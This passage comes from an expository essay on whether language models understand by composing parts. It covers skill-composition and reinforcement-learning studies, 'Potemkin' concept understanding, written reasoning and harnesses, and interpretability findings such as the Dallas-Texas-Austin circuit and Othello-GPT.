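When the researchers placed both blocks before the input and asked for the final result in one go, the models averaged at most 7.6%. When they ran the model twice, using the first skill's result as the second skill's input, the models averaged between 88% and 100%. In the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, they also trained each skill to work with other material around it. Every skill then scored 100% alone, but the median score for pairs was 0.3%.

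The skills did combine with operations included in their own training. In two of the models, the researchers trained skills alongside particular partners and got median scores of 98% and 95% for the pairs. They then replaced each partner with another block that performed the same operation. Every replacement scored at least 90% alone, but the scores for the pairs fell to 13% and 0.5%. The scores were zero for operations left out of that training. So two skills can perform the same operation alone without being interchangeable in combination, and testing each skill by itself can't reveal this.

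Reinforcement learning is closer to ordinary practice than learning from these blocks of numbers. The model attempts many problems, and training makes it more likely to repeat the kinds of attempt that succeed. The models in the following studies could also write out their steps.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, gave models of 4 to 8 billion parameters tasks such as editing a list. A single-step task might be to insert 4 at position 2 of [1, 2, 3], counting from 0, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. A combined task might add two more steps, deleting the item at position 0 and inserting 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3]. Models that practised only single steps improved at those but got little or no better at sequences that mixed insertions and deletions, whereas models that practised only the sequences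 got better at both.

Some of this difficulty comes from errors building up over many steps, which has nothing to do with combining. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it will complete ten steps without a mistake 60% of the time and thirty steps only 21%. He and colleagues include this build-up in their explanation, and add that someone who practises single steps may never meet the situations that arise halfway through a long task. The build-up of errors can't explain the silent failures on two facts, since two steps at 97% should succeed about 94% of the time.

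Other studies suggest that models need to practise the parts in combination. Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, trained models to transform strings of letters and left one operation out of the reinforcement learning. Practising that operation alone afterwards didn't repair the models' ability to use it in combinations, but practising combinations that contained it did.

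Results differ on how much a model must be shown before it can learn to combine its skills. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan et al., 2025) found that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine operations it already knows, such as applying one string transformation to the result of another. But in *Select and Improve* (2026), models that practised problems chaining three to five calculations improved greatly if they had first studied worked examples that chained two. Without such examples they didn't improve at all, though they could do each calculation. Kong and colleagues' analysis suggests this is because reinforcement learning strengthens what a model already does some of the time, so it can't help a model that never combines the calculations correctly. Perhaps Yuan's models learned because they sometimes got a combination right at the start.

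Practice on short combinations does carry over to longer ones. *Composition-RL* (2026) describes training models on pairs of problems in which the second needs the answer to the first. On chains of three problems, a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 69%, compared with 40% after ordinary reinforcement learning. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the scores were 78% and 58%.

This carry-over has limits. In the Countdown puzzle, a player combines given numbers to reach a target. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found that models applied what they had learned to puzzles with more numbers and to arrangements they had never practised. The models learned balanced solutions such as (3 + 5) × (7 − 4) = 24 before more deeply nested ones, and remained unreliable on solutions that keep nesting to the right, such as 2 × (3 + (4 + 5))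 = 24. In mathematics, *OMEGA* (2025) reports that models that had mastered two skills separately almost always failed on problems that needed both. The exceptions were pairs of conceptually close skills that the model had practised enough.

All this counts against the view that teaching the parts is enough for learning the whole, but it doesn't make the models very different from people. People also encounter most parts inside wholes. In the pirate game, participants never practised a colour or a shape by itself, and the one-year-olds heard "padu" only in phrases. The models need much more of this practice than people do, and they transfer less of it to parts they have seen only alone.

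### Defining a concept and using it

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue that exams test people's understanding only because people misunderstand things in a few predictable ways. Someone who can define a haiku can usually recognise one. Someone who thinks the lines have five, eight and five syllables will get the definition wrong and also write bad haikus, so one question is enough to expose the mistake. If language models can go wrong in ways that people don't, a correct definition is much weaker evidence that they understand. The name refers to Potemkin villages, façades that made a place look prosperous.

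Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology that the models had learned in their general training. The models defined the concepts correctly 94% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they still failed 40% of the tasks that required producing an example and 40% of those that required editing one. They were also wrong about 28% of the time when deciding whether something was an example. The paper reports this rate as 0.55, on a scale where 1 stands for guessing, which is wrong half the time.

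In one case, GPT-4o explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. It then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and when asked, it correctly said that the word didn't rhyme. GPT-4o could explain the scheme and recognize rhymes, but it didn't combine these abilities when it wrote the line. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that such cases show a model's grasp of a concept can be incoherent, not just mistaken.

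One can question the assumption that people who can define a concept can also use it, since a student who has memorised a textbook can often give perfect definitions and still do the exercises badly. Some of the tasks also leave room for disagreement. To test concepts such as the sunk cost fallacy, the researchers had experts label posts from an internet forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and a model that disagrees with a label may be right. These objections explain the poem less easily, because GPT-4o rejected its own line.

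The models are also old by now, all released by early 2025. But written reasoning didn't solve the problem at the time. DeepSeek-R1, the only one built to reason at length in writing, was best at classifying examples but tied for worst at editing them.

### Putting the steps on the page

Models that reason in writing now finish long, multi-step tasks. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task. Writing helps because it turns one hard question into several easy ones. Once a model has written "Tesla died at 86", finding element 86 is a single-fact question. For the same reason, Balesni and colleagues' models easily joined invented facts in writing, though they couldn't join them silently.

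A model can also combine silent and written composition. Allen-Zhu points out that a model that joins two facts in each written step could in principle reason twice as deeply in the same number of steps as a model that uses only one. According to *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, the difference between silent and written composition matters in practice because people can check only the reasoning that a model writes down.

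The software around a model, often called a harness, can take the division of labour further. It selects the model's input and carries out actions specified in the model's output. In *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) study a harness that keeps a long document outside the model's input. For example, to count how many of 10,000 questions are about people, the model can write a short program that splits the list into 200 batches of 50, sends each batch to a fresh copy of the model, and adds up the counts. No copy receives more than 50 questions, so a longer list only requires more batches.

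They trained a 30-billion-parameter model with this harness on short tasks and tested it on tasks 2 to 64 times longer, where it did nearly as well in many cases. The same model without a harness often did better in training but much worse on the longer tasks. They describe this as composition in the text instead of inside the neural network.

Whether such composition counts as the *model's* understanding depends partly on who does the composing. A person who needs a pencil to follow a long proof can still understand it. So can a reader who works out "Dogs dogs dog dog dogs" on paper, because they now actually understand a sentence they were already equipped to understand. By the same reasoning, a model that writes out its steps seems to understand the result if it chooses the steps itself and its answer depends on them. One can test whether the answer depends on the steps by changing the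 written "86" to "85" and checking whether the model answers astatine, which is element 85.

The separately trained digit skills fail the first condition. Two runs succeeded where one failed, but the researchers, not the model, did the composing. They decided which skill to apply and in what order, and passed the result from one run to the next.

The harness falls in between, because the model writes the program that splits up the work, while the software runs it and keeps the results. This is like Bob and his car's safety system. The model does much worse on long tasks without the harness, so the pair can do something the model can't do alone. This supports the processing version, because the pair works out the whole from its parts, and anyone can read the program to see how. It gives less support to the constitution version, because a correct total needn't mean that any one call to the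 model grasps what the whole list contains.

Writing out the steps also can't supply an understanding of the parts. Searle's man could write down every intermediate result in Chinese and still not know what any of it meant. Likewise, if a model misapplies a concept it can define, it may make the same mistake in every step that uses the concept, and a longer chain only gives it more chances to repeat it.

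## What the internal workings of language models show

When a model writes "Tesla died at 86" before naming radon, anyone can read the middle step. When it names radon without writing that step, it may still compute the step internally, or it may have memorized the answer. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out which by working out how trained networks compute their outputs. For machines, this is the most direct test of the processing version of the hypothesis.

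### Finding a feature

A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through its layers, each of which adds something to it. Most of the network's units, or neurons, respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that a model has to represent more things than it has neurons, so each thing gets its own direction in the space of these numbers, and the directions overlap slightly. Researchers call these directions, or the things they stand for, features.

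Researchers separate the features by training a second network to reproduce the model's activity while penalising it for using more than a few of its many units at once. Each unit then often responds to one recognisable thing, and they label it by looking at the texts that activate it most.

Beckmann and Queloz illustrate the next steps with a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, which Adly Templeton and colleagues found in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature responds to pictures of the bridge and to descriptions of it in different languages. It responds most strongly only to that bridge, so it isn't simply a feature for bridges or landmarks. When Templeton's team set the feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

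That intervention matters because a feature could track something without having any effect. A speedometer needle tracks a car's speed, but pushing the needle doesn't make the car go faster.

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) studied how features work together by building a replacement model that uses features in place of the original's neurons. For a single prompt, they graphed which features strengthen or weaken others, then removed the parts of the graph that mattered least to the output. The graph describes the replacement, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. They tested it by changing features in the original and checking whether the effects matched the graph.

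### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. They gave it the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". The graph contained these steps:

1. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, a word that isn't in the prompt.
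2. The word "capital" activates features that favour naming a capital.
3. Both groups activate features that favour the word "Austin".

When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model gave answers that weren't capitals.

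They then ran the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" to find the features for California. When they ran the Dallas sentence again with the Texas features turned down and the California features turned up, the model answered "Sacramento".

The swap is good evidence that the model combines two facts in this case, because a remembered answer to the whole sentence would have no middle step to change. It also shows that the later part of the computation can use a different U.S. state from the one it would normally receive. The step may be less general than a rule that finds the capital of anything, though. When the researchers tried places that aren't U.S. states, they sometimes had to activate those places' features more strongly to change the answer.

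Similar results have been found with other questions and other models. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) asked Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model from Google, 100 questions of this kind. Their automated method found features for the middle step in 97 cases, and a human check found them in two more. Suppressing these features made the right answer less likely and doubling their activity made it more likely, even for questions the model got wrong. *ADAG* (2026) mentions that other researchers found very similar steps in Llama 3.1 8B.

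However, the graph for Haiku also has direct connections from Dallas to Austin that bypass Texas, presumably because the two cities often appear together in the training text. The model therefore seems to work out the answer and partly remember it at the same time. The swap shows that changing the route through Texas can determine the answer, but it doesn't show how much each route normally contributes.

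### What the tracing leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from these successes, and they think even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

The replacement model is also a rough copy. Ameisen and colleagues excluded tokens that were easy to predict and found that the best replacement for a smaller, 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original about half the time. When they study a single prompt, they add correction terms to make the outputs match, but nobody can interpret these terms.

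The method also doesn't explain attention, the mechanism a transformer uses to fetch information from earlier words. The graphs keep the attention pattern fixed, so they can show that information about Texas reaches the end of the sentence, but not why the model fetched it. This is a serious gap for the hypothesis that understanding is built from parts, because a model that combines "dog", "chased" and "cat" has to fetch the right animal for each role.

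Even the list of parts depends on the method used to find them. When researchers allow more units, one feature often splits into several narrower ones. In the Dallas example, one of the Texas features responds to the state's law and government. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue that there may be no single correct way to divide up a network, just as a biologist can study an animal's organs or its cells. If so, it makes little sense to ask exactly how many parts a model's grasp of Texas has, but we can still ask whether a particular division lets us predict what happens when we change one of the parts.

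### A middle step that comes too late

Earlier work suggested why a model that knows two facts may fail to combine them. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the performer is John Lennon and his spouse is Yoko Ono. They excluded cases where the model gave the same answer to "The spouse of Imagine is" or "The spouse of the performer is", since it could have answered the full prompt without combining the facts.

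To look for the middle step, researchers copied the model's internal state at the word "Imagine" into another prompt that led the model to describe what the state contained. The six models tested named the middle person or thing in 41% to 78% of cases, usually from a state in an early layer. The final answer appeared in later layers, at the last word of the original prompt. In the 40-layer Llama 2 13B, on questions the model got right, the middle step appeared around layer 8 on average and the answer around layer 17.

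Biran and colleagues suspected that the later layers sometimes lack the fact needed for the second step. They tested this on questions that models got wrong even though they could supply both facts. They copied a state from a later layer into an earlier one, so that it passed through the layers in between again. This could correct between 32% and 66% of the wrong answers, depending on the model and on which word's state they copied.

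Biran and colleagues counted an answer as corrected if any choice of the two layers worked, and a 32-layer model offers hundreds of choices. Their figures therefore show how often a correction exists. They acknowledge that the method isn't a practical way to answer questions.

Zhang and colleagues' eight-layer model could join two facts only if the second had appeared in some combination during training. Their later work helps explain this failure. On a question about a single fact, the later layers only turn an answer that is already there into an output, and a simple linear formula reproduces almost all of what they do. Training on single facts therefore doesn't teach these layers to look up a second one.

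The researchers also replaced the model's state for a middle item with its state for the same item in a different fact. Early in training this usually made the answer wrong, but later the model still answered correctly. At about the same time, it got better at new combinations. The model had come to represent an item in the same way wherever the item appeared, which is close to what composition requires.

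Longer chains fit this step-by-step picture less well. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined questions that joined up to four facts and that GPT-J and Llama 3 8B had answered correctly. On average, for chains of four in Llama 3, they could read the final answer at the last word from about layer 4, but could read the first middle item, at the word where the chain starts, only from a point between layers 5 and 6. They saw no such reversal with two facts.

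They propose that the early layers recall many likely items at once and the later layers pick out the right one. A name that can be read from an early layer isn't necessarily one the model has selected, and readings from early layers are noisy, although the reversal remained after they filtered for noise. The finding makes it unlikely that models always look up one fact after another. Models may still combine the facts more loosely, much as listeners seem to start interpreting a sentence before they have finished processing its words.

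### Concepts, facts and principles

Beckmann and Queloz try to say what findings like these have to do with understanding. They start from the idea that to understand is to grasp connections, and they distinguish three tiers:

- *Conceptual understanding* requires connecting the different appearances of one thing, as the Golden Gate Bridge feature does for descriptions and pictures.
- *State-of-the-world understanding* requires connecting features in ways that match how things are, and sometimes keeping track as things change.
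- *Principled understanding* requires grasping a rule that ties many facts together.

Their main example of keeping track is Othello-GPT, a small network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the board or the rules. Players flip each other's discs, so the move that filled a square doesn't settle who holds it later. Yet the network nearly always produced legal moves, even after openings the researchers had kept out of its training.

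Li's team and later Neel Nanda's trained simple detectors to read the state of each square from the network's internal activity. Nanda's team found that the detectors worked best when trained to label discs "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white. When the researchers changed a disc in the network's internal representation of the board, the network chose moves that were legal only on the changed board.

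Beckmann and Queloz illustrate principled understanding with a network that Nanda's team trained to add on a clock with 113 hours. On this clock 55 + 71 is 13, because 126 is 13 more than 113. The network first memorised the sums it was trained on and failed on others. After about 10,000 passes through the training examples, its accuracy on new sums rose to almost 100%.

Inside, the researchers found that the network had learned to treat numbers as angles. To add $a$ and $b$, it turns through one angle and then the other. It gives each possible answer $c$ a score of roughly

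$$\sum_k \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right)$$

where $k$ is how many times faster than the basic clock a circle turns. The network used five speeds. A calculation with two speeds, 1 and 20, shows why it needs more than one. For 55 + 71 the scores are:

| Possible answer | Speed 1 | Speed 20 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 2.000 |
| 14 | 0.998 | 0.443 | 1.441 |
| 30 | 0.586 | 0.998 | 1.584 |

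The slow circle gives nearly the same score to 13 and 14, and the fast one does the same for 13 and 30, but only the right answer scores highly on both.

Whether the higher tiers are built on the lower ones depends on the tier. If a model stores the fact that the bridge is in San Francisco as a link between two features, it can't have the fact without both features. This fits the constitution version well, since the stored fact is just the features and the link between them.

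The clock network is a harder case because its method uses features for numbers but not the sums it had memorised. Training penalised large connection strengths, and this penalty removed the memorised sums after the general method had formed. So the network learned particular facts before the principle, but they didn't become part of its understanding of the principle. Adults who no longer count on their fingers are similar. The three main examples also come from three different networks, so they don't show any single model building each kind of understanding on the one below.

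### Many routes to one answer

Beckmann and Queloz describe a language model as a "motley mix" of mechanisms that run in parallel. To add 36 and 59, a Claude model estimates that the sum is about 92 and separately works out that it ends in 95. A crude mechanism can also override a better one. Researchers have found a circuit that tracks whether an argument is logically valid, yet the model accepts a valid argument more readily when it concludes that apples are fruits than when it concludes that some apples are institutions.

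According to *J-Space*, a Hugging Face commentary on research that Anthropic published in July 2026, a model seems to use the fact that a text is in Spanish along two routes. One supports its ordinary processing of the text, and the other lets it report the language and reason about it. The researchers' intervention disrupted only the reporting and reasoning.

This makes it harder to say whether a model understands something, because a single answer can come partly from combining facts, partly from memory and partly from a rule of thumb. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that even broad success is a weaker reason to trust a model than to trust a person. They accept that people use shortcuts too, but they think people can override them and look for a few principles that explain many things. People don't always do this. Some listeners thought the dog bit the man, for example, but people can usually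 see such a mistake when someone points it out.

### From working parts to understanding

Experiments like the California swap count strongly against the view that models only look up remembered answers. They are weaker evidence that models understand, because much simpler machines pass the same kind of test. A calculator has parts that hold numbers and a circuit that adds them. If we change a stored 3 to a 4, the sum goes up by one, as we would predict, but few people would say that the calculator understands addition.

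The clock network might understand addition when the calculator doesn't because the network learned its method from examples, whereas engineers designed the calculator's. But engineers could copy the finished network into a chip, which would have the same circuit without having learned anything. If the chip understands addition on the clock, it is hard to see why the calculator doesn't understand ordinary addition. If the chip doesn't, then understanding depends partly on a system's history, and we can't establish it just by inspecting the mechanism.

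A better answer is that the calculator's numbers connect to almost nothing else. Someone who understands addition can also use it to split a bill or notice that a total looks wrong. The Texas features are more promising, since the same model can use what it knows about Texas in many conversations. But then the case for understanding depends on how many such connections the model has and how well it uses them, and one traced circuit is only a little evidence of that.

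### What the Texas features are about

A critic can accept all these connections and still deny that the Texas features represent Texas itself. The model learned from text, so perhaps they represent only the word "Texas" and the words that tend to appear near it.

Williams and colleagues distinguish a representation's vehicle, which is the internal pattern that does the representing, from its content, which is what the pattern represents. The word "feature" tends to blur this distinction. The California swap is good evidence about the vehicle because it shows what changing the pattern does, but it is much weaker evidence about content. "California" and "Sacramento" occur together in text just as the state and its capital go together in the world, so we would expect the same result whether the pattern stood for a place or for a word.

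The critic's objection is weaker for models that take pictures as well as text. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) describes a model that was shown a Canadian flag and asked which division of the country contains its capital. It answered "Ottawa, Ontario". When the researchers altered the internal state that represented the country, it answered "Athens, Attica", though the flag and the question were the same. The state therefore doesn't depend on reading a country's name. The critic can still reply that the model has only linked pictures of flags to words and has no direct experience of Canada.

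Beckmann and Queloz suggest that training can give an internal state the function of representing something, because training keeps the states that help the model succeed. The state can then misrepresent, as it did when Claude described itself as a bridge. Whether this is enough for the state to be about the world depends on what its function was. If it was only to predict the next word, the critic will say that the state is about words.

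Another reply is that human understanding also consists of mechanisms, and that neuroscientists find patterns in the brain much as interpretability researchers find features in models. This is a good reply to anyone who says a model can't understand because it is only doing arithmetic. It doesn't answer Searle, who denied only that running a program is enough for understanding, or a critic who thinks brain patterns are about places because people see and visit them.

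Researchers also use findings about brains and language models for different purposes. When Frankland and Greene found patterns for who did what to whom, they already knew that their volunteers understood "The truck hit the ball", and the scans helped to explain how. With a language model, researchers use the same sort of finding to argue that the model understands at all. We don't normally need such evidence for people. We believe that a friend knows where Dallas is because of what the friend says and does, such as giving directions, spotting a mistake on a map or explaining why the drive from Austin takes three hours.
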